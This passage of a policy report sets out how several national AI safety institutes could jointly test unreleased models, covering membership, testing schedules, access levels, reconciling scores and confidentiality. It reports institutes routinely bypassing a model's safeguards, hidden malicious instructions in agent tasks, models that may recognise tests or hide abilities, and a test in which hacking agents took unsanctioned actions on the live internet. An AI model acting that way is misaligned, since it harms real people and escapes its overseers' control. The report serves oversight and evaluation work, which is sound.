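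Early access would be more valuable for an open-weight model because the developer can't recall it after release. It might also be easier to get. If the White House keeps such models out of its review, no US test has to come first, and any institute the developer was willing to work with could lead.

### Who belongs

A college has to decide which institutes can test a model usefully and safely, and which countries need to know the results. These decisions depend on different criteria, and the answers only partly overlap.

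A country's need depends on how many users it has and how exposed it is. The number of users should count both as a share of the model's users worldwide and as a share of the country's adults. Exposure means the damage the model could do to hospitals, power grids, banks and government offices, and a country can be exposed without having any users. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a malicious program that disrupted hospitals across England in 2017 while spreading by accident to more than 200,000 computers worldwide. A country that runs the same software as everyone else would be exposed to such an attack, whichever model the attacker had used.

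Ability depends on testing skill and security. An institute could show its skill by reproducing another member's results on a public model, or by demonstrating expertise the others lack, such as in a particular language. The security standard should vary with the kind of access, because an institute that only sends questions to a model on the developer's computers needs less protection than one that stores the model. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) has a matrix of the risks of different types of access, which could serve as a starting point for closed models.

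Legal power is harder to weigh, because it strengthens a regulator's claim to take part in the tests but also makes developers wary. Access is voluntary almost everywhere, so a developer can in practice veto any member of the core, and it will probably care more about skill and security than about the strength of a country's legal claim. It seems best to treat legal power as a reason to include a regulator, but never as a requirement.

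The table applies these criteria to five invented countries and one invented model.

| Country | Users (share of its adults) | Exposure of critical systems | Testing skill | Security | Legal power over the model | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldria (home) | 60 million (30%) | High | Good | High | None | Core, as lead |
| Borvia | 20 million (40%) | High | Excellent | High | None | Core, as deputy |
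| Cantara | 40 million (20%) | High | Fair | High | Can restrict supply | Core |
| Dorland | 3 million (60%) | Very high | Two testers, rare language | Safe for reports but not for models | None | Wider group |
| Estmark | 15 million (15%) | Medium | Good | Low | Can restrict supply | Non-member |

Aldria, Borvia and Cantara would test the model. Cantara's testers are only moderately skilled, but it is included because its government may have to decide whether to restrict the model and shouldn't have to rely on secondhand accounts.

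Dorland has about 2% of the users in the table, so a rule based on the developer's business would probably leave it out. Yet its hospitals and tax office rely on the model. Dorland can't store an unreleased model safely, so it joins the wider group, which receives results but not the model. It could ask the core to include some tasks in Dorland's language, and its two testers could help write them.

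Security works better as a minimum standard for membership than as one score among several, because a leak would hurt every member. Estmark has five times as many users as Dorland and better testers, but suppose its security service can legally demand anything its institute holds. Adding up scores might let Estmark's users and testers outweigh that risk. As a non-member, Estmark would get the published report and any urgent warning about software it uses. It should also hear why it was left out and what change in its law would let it in.

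Thurnherr proposes stricter limits on sharing. The UK and US institutes would by default share test standards, software and lessons about running an institute with the whole network. They would decide case by case whether to share results from pre-release tests, and would do so only after the model was released. Access to unreleased models and results shared before release fall into a "high trust" category, which the two institutes would not share with the network but might share with particular allies. This is because companies may stop cooperating with an institute that shares too much, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

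This advice is sensible for an institute with privileged access, and it fits a small core. But under it, Dorland would have to wait for the results until people were already using the model. A compromise would give the wider group short warnings before release and fuller results afterwards. Thurnherr also wrote when Britain's privileged access looked secure, and noted that such conditions might not last. Any institute that argues for a small core should consider how it would fare if the same rules left it out.

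### Countries that bear the risk without a seat

Dorland at least receives results, whereas many real countries have no testing institute and too few users to interest a developer. They run the same software as everyone else but have less money to fix it. In June, Chatham House said that most of the world was shut out of the models with advanced hacking abilities. Only 12 main partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, had access to Mythos Preview, along with more than 40 other organisations and a few governments.

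Giving every country the model would not resolve the objection to leaving some out, since a government with no testers would learn nothing from it. But the objection also concerns which risks are tested and who is warned first. A group of rich countries might never test how a model behaves in Swahili, or might warn its own hospitals weeks before those in other countries.

One remedy is regional representation. Kenya's institute, the only African member of the network, could hypothetically hold a seat on behalf of several neighbouring governments. But Kenya would learn things it wasn't free to pass on, so its neighbours would need at least a promise that it could tell them whether the group had found a serious flaw and what to do about it. They would also want a say in who represented them, since Kenya's interests differ from theirs.

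Several small countries could instead share the cost of one institute. In the earlier invented example, none of the ten host countries would pay for a thorough test alone, but a tenth of the cost would be 0.3, well below the 1.85 that each expected to lose. The countries would have to agree on where to put the institute and whom to hire, and it might take years to reach the standard of the core. Secondments would be quicker, and the agreement between the British and Australian institutes already includes staff exchanges. A core institute could host a tester from a country like Dorland, who would work under its security rules and take the skills home.

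Chatham House suggests that middle powers negotiate with the developers as a bloc. They have something to offer because the companies want government customers to trust them and want to avoid a crisis that disrupts everyone's systems. The network gives these countries a place to coordinate, although it was not designed for political action. This bargaining favors countries with large markets over poor ones unless the bloc insists on terms that cover both. The least demanding such term would be a duty to warn every affected country, member or not, before publishing the details of a serious flaw.

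### Who tests first

In a hypothetical example, a developer allows 30 days between finishing a model and releasing it. The home institute needs 20 days for its tests, and two partner institutes need 14 days each. If the institutes test at the same time, they need another five days to reconcile their results. The 30 days end at the public release, unlike the window in the June executive order.

| Order of testing | Calculation | Total days | Compared with the 30-day window |
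|---|---|---|---|
| Home first, then the partners one after the other | 20 + 14 + 14 | 48 | 18 days over |
| Home first, then both partners together | 20 + 14 + 5 | 39 | 9 days over |
| All three at once | 20 + 5 | 25 | 5 days to spare |
| Staggered, with partners starting after 6 days | 6 + 14 + 5 | 25 | 5 days to spare |
| Staggered, with partners starting after 10 days | 10 + 14 + 5 | 29 | 1 day to spare |

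Testing one after the other gives the home government time to patch its systems, lets the developer support only one team at a time, and lets each institute build on the previous report. If the home institute finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, the partners can test the repair. But the full sequence takes 48 days. If the developer releases the model on day 30, the first partner will have had it for only 10 of the 14 days it needs, and the second partner's turn won't begin until day 34, four days after the public release. The developer could wait until day 48, but a voluntary arrangement doesn't oblige it to, and a competitor might release its own model in the meantime.

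When everyone tests at once, all the results arrive before release, but the developer has five days to act on them, which isn't long to repair a serious flaw. The developer also has to support three teams at once, and the teams may waste days discovering the same thing. It should leave the model unchanged during testing, or the institutes will be comparing results from different versions. The home government gives up its head start, and three institutes hold an unreleased model from the first day.

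The staggered order is the most promising because the home tests can start six days early without delaying the finish. They take six days longer than the partners' tests, so if the partners start on day 6, everyone finishes on day 20, just as if they had all started together. The longest head start that fits into the 30 days is 11 days, but it would leave the developer no time to fix anything. A compromise with Washington might lie between six and 11 days, with both figures recalculated from the tests' real durations. US agencies would learn of the most urgent dangers first if they tested for them in the opening days.

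OpenAI proposes a legal deadline for CAISI's review. If CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty, which protects the developer from an overworked institute. Under a home-first order, however, CAISI's delays would use up the partners' testing days, and the developer could release the model whether or not they had finished. OpenAI also wants companies to be free to share models with trusted outside testers "before or alongside" CAISI's review. It doesn't say whether that includes foreign institutes. If it does, a developer could give the partners access on time even if CAISI was running late.

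For the same reason, the agreement should set a date for the partners to start testing. If they can start only "when the home tests are complete", the home institute can use up the whole window without refusing anyone access. A partner's access might then shrink gradually, from 14 days with one model to nine with the next and two with the one after that, with a plausible excuse each time. Or the partner might get the model on time but only in the public version, with safeguards that block the tests it wanted to run. The clearest sign of failure is a partner getting no access before launch, as happened to AISI in September with Mythos 5.1. The secretariat could catch less obvious failures by recording, for each release, how many days each member had with the model before launch and which version it got.

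## Deciding what access to share and how to combine the results

A college has to decide what each member gets, how deep into the model that access goes, and how to combine the results. If "access" covered everything from attacking the model to reading a summary of somebody else's attack, the secretariat's record of who had a model before launch, and for how long, would mean little. Two governments could both truthfully say they took part in the tests even if only one had used the model.

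### Four ways to share a test

The fullest form of sharing is separate access, where the developer gives each institute its own account on the model and the institute runs whatever tests it likes. An institute can then repeat a surprising result, follow up a hunch and keep its test questions secret from the others. But it needs its own testers, computers and secure network, and each extra account means more work and risk for the developer.

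In a joint test, the members agree on the tasks and settings, and one institute, the host, runs them for everybody. The other members can help write the tasks. Afterwards they can read the transcripts, which record what the model did at each step. This is enough to catch a wrong score or a broken task. But if they think of another test while reading, they have to ask the host to run it.

Kenya's institute has been in this position. In July 2025 the international network held a joint exercise on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the simulated tools they needed. Singapore then ran them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed every member's published role in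 the network's exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the models as well. Kenya has no documented run in any exercise, but neither does Canada, so national income can't fully explain which institutes run the models.

Adan and colleagues argue that to be independent, an institute must be able to run and repeat tests itself and carry on after the project ends, so writing tasks for someone else's test isn't enough. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the exercise. This is good advice for public models, but it would be harder to follow before a release because the developer would have to protect an account for every participant.

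A visit is an easier way to let a partner see the test for itself. The partner's testers go to the host's facility, where they watch the model at work, read the raw output and can ask for another attempt on the spot. The only information that leaves the building is what they remember and are free to repeat, so most of the security work is vetting the visitors. The closest precedent comes from within the US government, where specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed the transcripts when the US institute tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024.

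Passing on a report is the form of sharing that takes the least effort. A partner that only reads the report can check whether it is complete and consistent, but not whether the tests worked. The partner also depends entirely on the host to be candid, a weakness that hurt bank supervisors in a crisis.

The table uses invented figures to compare the four forms for three institutes. A full test takes one institute 12 person-weeks. A joint test adds 3 person-weeks of planning and analysis for each of the three institutes. A visit takes each of the two partner institutes 2 person-weeks, and reading a report properly takes each partner 1.

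| Form | What a partner can check | Security cost | Total staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate access | Almost anything, including its own new ideas | Three places that could leak | 36 person-weeks |
| Joint test | Tasks, settings, transcripts and scores | One test site, but transcripts travel | 21 person-weeks |
| Visit | Whether the host runs the tests as described | One test site, with visitors to vet | 16 person-weeks |
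| Report | Whether the account is complete and consistent | Only the report travels | 14 person-weeks |

A college can use different forms for different tests. In the invented group of countries from the previous section, Aldria and Borvia could each test the model's hacking ability separately, because a missed finding would do the most damage there. All the members could share a joint test of languages, with Dorland's two testers writing some of the tasks. Cantara, whose government may have to defend a restriction in court, should run at least some of the important tests itself.

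### Levels of technical access

Institutes with separate access may still see very different amounts of the model. Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the fullest legal list of what a tester can ask for. It applies when the Commission formally requests access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it under the AI Act. The regulation came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

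The article lists access through a programming interface, internal access, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, but the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. The article doesn't specify which level each kind of test needs, so the last column of the table is a suggestion.

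| Level | What the tester gets | Tests that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Answers to questions, as a customer would get them | Behaviour in different languages, and whether known tricks defeat the public safeguards |
| Interface with reduced safeguards | The same, with filters off or less training to refuse | What the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards |
| Internal access | Staff tools, earlier versions and data from the filters | How well each safeguard works by itself, and what changed between versions |
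| Inspecting and changing the model's state | A view of the calculations inside the model, and a way to alter them | Whether the model recognises a test or hides an ability |
| Weights | The trained parameters | Whether further training strips out the safeguards |
| Source code | The programs around the model | Whether the filters cover every route to the model |
| Hosting infrastructure | The computers that run the model | How well the developer protects it from theft, and whether customers get the version that the institutes tested |

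Article 2 doesn't list reduced safeguards as a separate level, but the developer must make sure that no technical constraint would "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A filter that refuses every question about hacking would surely be such a constraint in a test of hacking ability.

Speed can also limit testing, so the Commission may set minimum performance requirements, including how fast the model responds and how many requests it can handle. One of the network's exercises in 2025 used 130,000 attempts at hacking questions. If the model had made them one at a time, at a hypothetical ten seconds each, the test would have taken 15 days.

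Adan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that querying a model and seeing its answers is not enough for many rigorous audits, though they add that this depends on what the evaluator wants to know. They also draw on a published standard for third-party evaluation. It says that, at a minimum, testers should be able to ask the model open-ended questions, have enough computing power and time to explore, and control their own methods and how they present the results.

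Before a release, a college could probably learn most of what it wants to know about dangerous abilities through an interface with reduced safeguards. Tests that need the weights are better left to the home institute, working at the developer's site, because the US government would have a stronger legal case for refusing if an American developer sent the weights abroad.

Developers normally log what their users send, so a developer could learn an institute's test questions and guess what worries its government. Under Article 2, the Commission can make the developer disable logging that could track or record the Commission's access. It can do this only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so a developer could reasonably argue for keeping a bare count of how much computing each account uses.

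Turning off the developer's logs also removes a possible way to detect a stolen account or an agent doing something it shouldn't. The institute then has to keep complete logs of its own and watch them during the test. Under a sensible division, the institute would see the content of the tests, the developer would see only the volume of traffic, and either could raise an alarm.

Only the Commission has these powers, and it can enforce them with fines. CAISI and AISI would have to negotiate the same terms with each developer. The list would still help them, because if an agreement provides for "access" without specifying a level, a speed and a logging rule, the developer decides all three.

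### The American and British tests of 2024

In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, which became CAISI in 2025) and its British counterpart jointly tested two models before their release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They gave each developer their findings before the release and published a report some weeks after it. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are now useful only for learning about method.

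Each institute ran its own tests, although they called the tests joint. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes them as separate but complementary. To test hacking, the US institute used 40 public challenges, while the UK institute used 47, including 32 private ones that it or its contractors had developed. The table gives the main published scores, with the score of the best older model in brackets.

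| Tasks | Tester | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The two institutes used different tasks, so together they covered a wider range, but their scores can't be used to check one institute against the other. Their findings on Claude's safeguards confirmed each other most clearly. The US institute got past the safeguards in most cases with publicly known methods, and the UK institute did so routinely with a mixture of public and private ones. Neither institute's conclusion depended on the other's choice of methods. The UK institute didn't publish its biology findings for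 either model, so a partner that relied on the public reports would have had only the US institute's.

Two official accounts of the same test give different scores for o1 at apprentice level. NIST's web overview, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives 36%, ten points behind the best older model. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%, level with that model. One of the figures is probably an error. A partner that had received only the overview would have thought o1 was clearly weaker, and even with both documents it would have needed the logs to resolve the discrepancy.

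The British scores also differ between the two tests. The older models in the o1 test were o1-preview, GPT-4o and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes had named the same four in the Claude test, where the best published apprentice-level score was 36%, but one of them reached 46% in the o1 test. Either UK AISI had changed how it ran or scored the challenges, or it had not given that part of the Claude test to one of the four. Scores can apparently differ by ten points between two tests by one institute, so a gap of that size between two institutes isn't cause for alarm until they have compared methods.

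The version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version, and it often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting answers. The testers adjusted their software to help it recover, but US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version better adapted to using tools might do better on many of the tests. A low score before release is therefore weak reassurance about the model that customers will get.

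### The network's three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran exercises closer to what a college of regulators would need, because its members tried to get comparable results from the same models.

| Date | Leads | Models | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|---|
| October and November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | The three leads |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Singapore for languages and the UK for hacking, with partial repeats by Australia and Japan |
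| July 2025 | Singapore and UK | Unnamed open and closed models | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia for hacking |

In the 2024 pilot, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described as a proof of concept, the three lead institutes gave Meta's open Llama model the same set of school maths problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the way their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. After the corrections, the score in Singapore's test rose by about six points to 96.2%.

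The pilot's reading test produced a larger gap, and no bug caused it. The UK scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the US at 82.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. The US had let the model reason before answering and had spent more time refining its instructions. All three scores could be right, since each measured how well the model did with the help that country gave it.

For the February 2025 exercise, the members agreed their instructions and software for the hacking tests in advance, which saved time later. Grading was the main difficulty. Another AI model graded the answers in ten languages, and its results looked fairly similar across them. Human reviewers then found errors in several languages, especially ones with little training data such as Telugu and Farsi (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*,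 2025). The reviewers also sometimes disagreed about what the grading rules meant. Vij recommends testing the AI grader by varying the model and the wording and language of its instructions (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026).

Grading became even harder in July 2025, when the members tested whether agents would help with fraud or leak private data. Seah and colleagues report that one AI grader disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and another on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. The graders were usually too lenient, and they were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

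Canada's reviewers found that the agents looked safer in Farsi than in English when an ordinary user's task contained a hidden malicious instruction. They concluded that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi and would probably become less safe as they improved. If two institutes had each tested one language, they could have disagreed about which result was right.

In the hacking tests of the same exercise, the institutes varied one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference to the success rate, and none mattered nearly as much as which set of tasks the institutes used. When the testers doubled the limit on how much text the models could process, the models solved almost no extra tasks. Running each task ten times instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty. One model did worse, though, when the testers made its answers more random.

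Faults in the test environment were a bigger worry. On one of the two sets of tasks, a search of the transcripts found signs of a missing file, a failed connection or a similar fault in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one case the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and that mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. The scores may therefore have been too low, although a better model might have found a way round such faults.

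Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025. In 2026 the network has concentrated on its guidance, and in February its members were still discussing what information they should share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). The network has practised reconciling results, but none of its three exercises is known to have used an unreleased model, so it has not practised this with a launch date approaching.

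### When two institutes get different scores

In an invented example, institutes in Aldria and Borvia each run the same 40 hacking tasks on one unreleased model. Aldria reports that the model solved 16 tasks (40%), and Borvia reports that it solved 22 (55%). The two institutes should go through the likely causes of the difference in order before calling it a disagreement.

They first check the model version. Each institute should have recorded the developer's exact label for the version and which safeguards were off. If Aldria tested Monday's version and Borvia tested Thursday's, they may both be right. Here both the labels and the safeguards match.

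Next they compare tools, which include the instructions, the software around the model and the program that scores the answers. They find in the transcripts that two tasks were impossible on Aldria's computers because a file was missing. Aldria repairs the tasks and the model solves both, which raises Aldria's score to 18 tasks, or 45%.

They then compare the number of attempts. Aldria gave the model one try at each task, while Borvia gave it five and counted a task as solved if any of them worked. The extra tries make a large difference. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent try has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five. US AISI and UK AISI report that in the real test of o1, the model solved 35% of the US institute's tasks on an average attempt, but 45% at least once in ten attempts. When they count only the first attempts, Borvia's score falls to 20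 tasks, or 50%.

| Stage | Aldria | Borvia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Same model version confirmed | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Aldria's broken tasks repaired | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| First attempts only | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

The remaining five-point difference is two tasks out of 40, which leaves sampling error as a possible explanation. With 40 tasks and scores near 50%, the standard error of each score is about 8 points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 39). That mostly reflects how much a score might change if the institutes had picked 40 other tasks. Since they used the same tasks, it is better to compare their results task by task.

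Suppose the model solved the same 15 tasks for both institutes, three others only for Aldria, and five others only for Borvia. If chance alone decided which institute saw each of those eight solved, a split at least as uneven as three to five would happen about 73% of the time, so the difference needs no other explanation. The institutes can jointly report that the model solved 45% to 50% of the tasks at the first attempt, and 55% when Borvia gave it five attempts.

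But it shouldn't drop the 55% as a mistake, because an attacker can usually try again and often knows at once whether an attack has worked. For a dangerous ability, the higher score is often more useful, provided the tester got it fairly, because one good demonstration is enough to show that the model can do something. Averaging the original scores to get 47.5% would be worse than reporting either, since no test produced that result.

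Suppose instead that the checks find nothing wrong and the scores stay at 40% and 55%. The model solved 15 tasks for both institutes, one only for Aldria and seven only for Borvia. A split that uneven would happen by luck about 7% of the time, which is suspicious but not conclusive. The easiest next step is for each institute to rerun those eight tasks several times, then swap software and repeat the runs. If the model does better with Borvia's software whichever institute runs it, the cause is in the software, even if nobody has identified it yet.

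If a college has no time left for that before the release, it should give its members both scores, the settings behind them, what the institutes have ruled out and what they would still like to test. The lead shouldn't be able to remove either score. Institutes may also agree on the numbers but disagree about what they mean, as the Belgian and Dutch supervisors of Fortis did, so each should be able to add a signed paragraph with its own view of the danger. The confidentiality terms should set out who outside the college may read this material.

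Institutes that compare results may look for bugs only when their scores differ. In the pilot, Singapore found its problem because its score differed from the others. If all three institutes had made the same mistake, their scores would have matched and nobody would have looked for it. An institute that knows its partner's result may also keep adjusting until it gets the same one. The pilot's participants discussed registering their methods in advance. A college could go further and have each member submit its first scores to the secretariat before seeing anyone else's, so that later corrections remain visible.

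### Keeping the tests contained

Whoever runs a test also needs secure hosting, both to prevent leaks and to contain an agent that may act outside the test when given a hacking task.

In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, some agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet that affected real people and organisations. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this happened in 10 of 122 runs, AISI contained it within about an hour of discovering it, and its investigation found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. Its general security monitoring eventually detected unusual traffic, but AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran.

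UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests and reassessed how it designed them, and that it could now resume most of its work. The pause appears to have been in effect when Mythos 5.1 launched. AISI didn't get to test that model beforehand, but US officials gave a different reason for holding models back.

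If one institute hosts every joint test for a college of regulators and has to stop for several weeks, joint testing stops for every member. A second member should therefore have a working copy of the test environment, even if it normally runs only a small part of the tests. If the two sites use the same network settings, each should check them separately, because one mistake could close both.

The members also need a few common rules for any site that hosts an unreleased model. Internet access should be off unless a named person has approved it for that test. Someone with the authority to stop the agents should watch them while they work. The members should agree in advance who will warn the developer, the affected organisations and each other. AISI had to contact several outside parties and was planning an independent review. It would have had more people to tell if its tests had belonged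 to a group of governments.

Separate access through the developer's interface keeps the weights on the developer's computers. The tester's site still needs the same controls as it would if the model ran there, because an agent acts through the tools that the tester gives it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside the developers, and several governments could in principle use the same evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors station permanently in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

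OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators could help a college with its two scarcest resources, time and deep access. People who work inside a company every week may see a model long before an institute gets an account, and they can examine it without sending anything abroad. One team could also answer the same question for ten governments, so that ten institutes wouldn't each have to ask the developer.

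Unlike a resident bank examiner, whose supervisor can give the bank orders, METR is there because the developers invited it. The agreed scope may leave out what a government most wants to know. Even a short delay in publication could mean a finding comes out after the model's release. METR is also American, so an order like the one on Fable 5 might stop it from passing technical details to foreign governments.

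The European Commission would also have difficulty appointing an embedded evaluator as one of its own independent experts. Article 3 of the implementing regulation requires it to consider any contract between the expert and the developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically exclude anyone, but an evaluator whose access depends on an agreement with the developer would have to explain that relationship.

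Embedded evaluators would therefore be more useful for checking the institutes' work than for replacing it. They could confirm that every institute received the same version of the model, that the developer had turned off the logging it promised to turn off, and that the released model was the one the institutes had tested. An outside institute can hardly check any of these things itself. The evaluators could report each result as a yes or no, which would give the developer very little to redact.

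## Writing the confidentiality terms

A college that tests an unreleased model collects information that several parties want to keep secret, for different reasons. One test report might describe the developer's filters, a way round them, the attack code the model then wrote and the classified method a security agency used to score it. If the members apply one confidentiality rule to the whole report, they will either share the attack code too widely or keep the warning that the filters can be bypassed from people who need it.

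### Four kinds of secret

The terms have to distinguish between trade secrets, unfixed security flaws, dangerous technical details and classified methods. A leak would hurt different parties in each case, which affects who can reasonably agree to share the information.

| Kind of secret | Example | Who is harmed by a leak | Who can consent to sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Source code, training methods, a launch date | Mainly the developer | The developer |
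| Security flaws | A way past the safeguards that still works | The model's users, and anyone an attacker reaches through it | The institute that found the flaw, after telling the developer |
| Dangerous technical detail | Working attack code, or steps for growing a pathogen | The public in any country | Nobody can consent for the victims, so the finder should send it only to people who need it for a specific task |
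| Classified methods | A secret test of hacking ability | The government that owns the test, and everyone who relies on its results | That government |

Flaws become much less sensitive once the developer has fixed them, but attack code may keep working without the model. A developer should be able to veto the release of its source code but not a warning about a flaw, because most of the harm from the flaw would fall on other people.

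Governments can also keep too much secret on the grounds that their methods are classified. The Next Web reported in August that the White House had classified the benchmarks and thresholds in its testing framework, while the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. The same distinction is sensible for a college, because the test questions need protecting but a developer gains little from knowing who reviews the results and by when.

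*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting information by recipient. Details of training runs and planned uses would go only to governments, while risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to other developers and outside experts. The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap, since a new training technique can be both a commercial advantage and a safeguard. A college of regulators would therefore be safer marking each part of a document than the document as a whole.

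### How financial supervisors share confidential information

Banks tell their supervisors things that would alarm depositors or help rivals, and they would be less open if supervisors could repeat them freely. A legal duty of professional secrecy prevents supervisors from doing so. Under the EU's 2013 banking directive, this duty covers a supervisor's current and former staff. Except in cases the law lists, they can disclose what they learned only in a summary that doesn't identify the bank.

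Under the directive, these secrecy rules don't stop members of a college from exchanging confidential information with each other. Supervisors from outside the EU can join only if their secrecy rules are equivalent to the EU's "in the opinion of all competent authorities", so one doubtful member can keep an outsider out. The foreign law can be worded differently, but it must protect the same information, bind the same people and allow disclosure in similarly few cases.

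The directive also lets supervisors use confidential information only for their supervisory duties, which include imposing penalties and defending their decisions in court. If the information came from another EU country, they need that country's express agreement before they disclose it to an authority outside the EU. This is originator consent, the rule that a recipient needs the supplier's permission to pass information on. For example, a French supervisor that gave its Spanish counterpart an inspection report could let it send the report to a Brazilian supervisor on the condition that the report is used only to review the bank's capital.

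Securities regulators, which police share and bond markets, have a wider arrangement. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) adopted a multilateral memorandum of understanding in 2002, and well over a hundred authorities have signed it. A regulator investigating insider trading can ask a foreign signatory for bank and brokerage records, the identity of an account's real owner, or a witness statement. The regulator has to explain in its request what it is investigating and why it wants the material.

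The regulator may use the material for the purpose stated in its request, including civil or criminal proceedings, and needs consent for any other purpose. It must otherwise keep the material confidential. If a court or another body makes a legally enforceable demand for the material, the regulator must notify the supplier before complying and claim any available legal exemptions. The supplier can refuse a request that would break its own law or harm the public interest. Before signing, applicants must show that their domestic law lets them meet these terms.

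Most of these terms would suit model testing. The main difference is that IOSCO's memorandum exists to help regulators enforce the law, and a signatory can usually compel a bank or broker to produce the records. CAISI and AISI have no such power, so developers could deny them access if an agreement treated every finding as evidence.

### Courts, information requests and parliaments

A non-binding memorandum can't override a court order. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London published seven paragraphs about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee, based on what US intelligence had told Britain in confidence. The foreign secretary had argued that publication would damage intelligence sharing. The judges decided to publish partly because an American court had already published similar findings. Parliament later passed a law narrowing the courts' power to order such disclosure.

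A memorandum can require the recipient to warn its partner about a request for disclosure and to argue for secrecy. It can also serve as evidence that the information was shared in confidence. Under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, information obtained from another state is confidential for as long as the terms on which it was obtained require it to be. Officials must still weigh the public interest in releasing it, so a written promise of confidence helps AISI refuse a request but does not guarantee that it can.

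The American test case concerns the White House's unpublished framework. According to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework on 7 August, and two of them had not acknowledged the request by 1 September. The group sued that day, arguing that the executive branch was choosing who could release and use frontier AI models with no outside oversight (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

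On 30 October the government refused to release any records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it had reached an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) puts the total at 30 records and 60 pages. They included the seven-page framework, which the government withheld partly on national security grounds. That exemption covers only properly classified information, and nobody has explained why it would apply when the White House maintained in August that the framework was unclassified.

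Another 28 records were messages to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model. The government argued that these names came from the companies' confidential customer lists. By that reasoning, a college's own record of who received a model could be a trade secret, so developers should agree at the outset that the names of government recipients are not trade secrets.

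No court ruling on these exemptions had appeared by early November. For now, a foreign institute has little reason to fear that an information request in Washington will expose its findings. But one of the statutes the government relied on for this protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it, so a college shouldn't make its promises depend on laws that may lapse.

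Requests from legislatures are harder to refuse. The exemptions in the US Freedom of Information Act don't justify withholding anything from Congress, whose committees can issue subpoenas. Committees of the British House of Commons can call for documents, although forcing a minister to produce them generally takes a vote of the whole House. In the BCCI inquiry, American investigators quoted an internal Bank of England memo. Members of a college can at least agree to offer a closed briefing first and to ask the committee not to publish attack code.

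### What the AI agreements leave out

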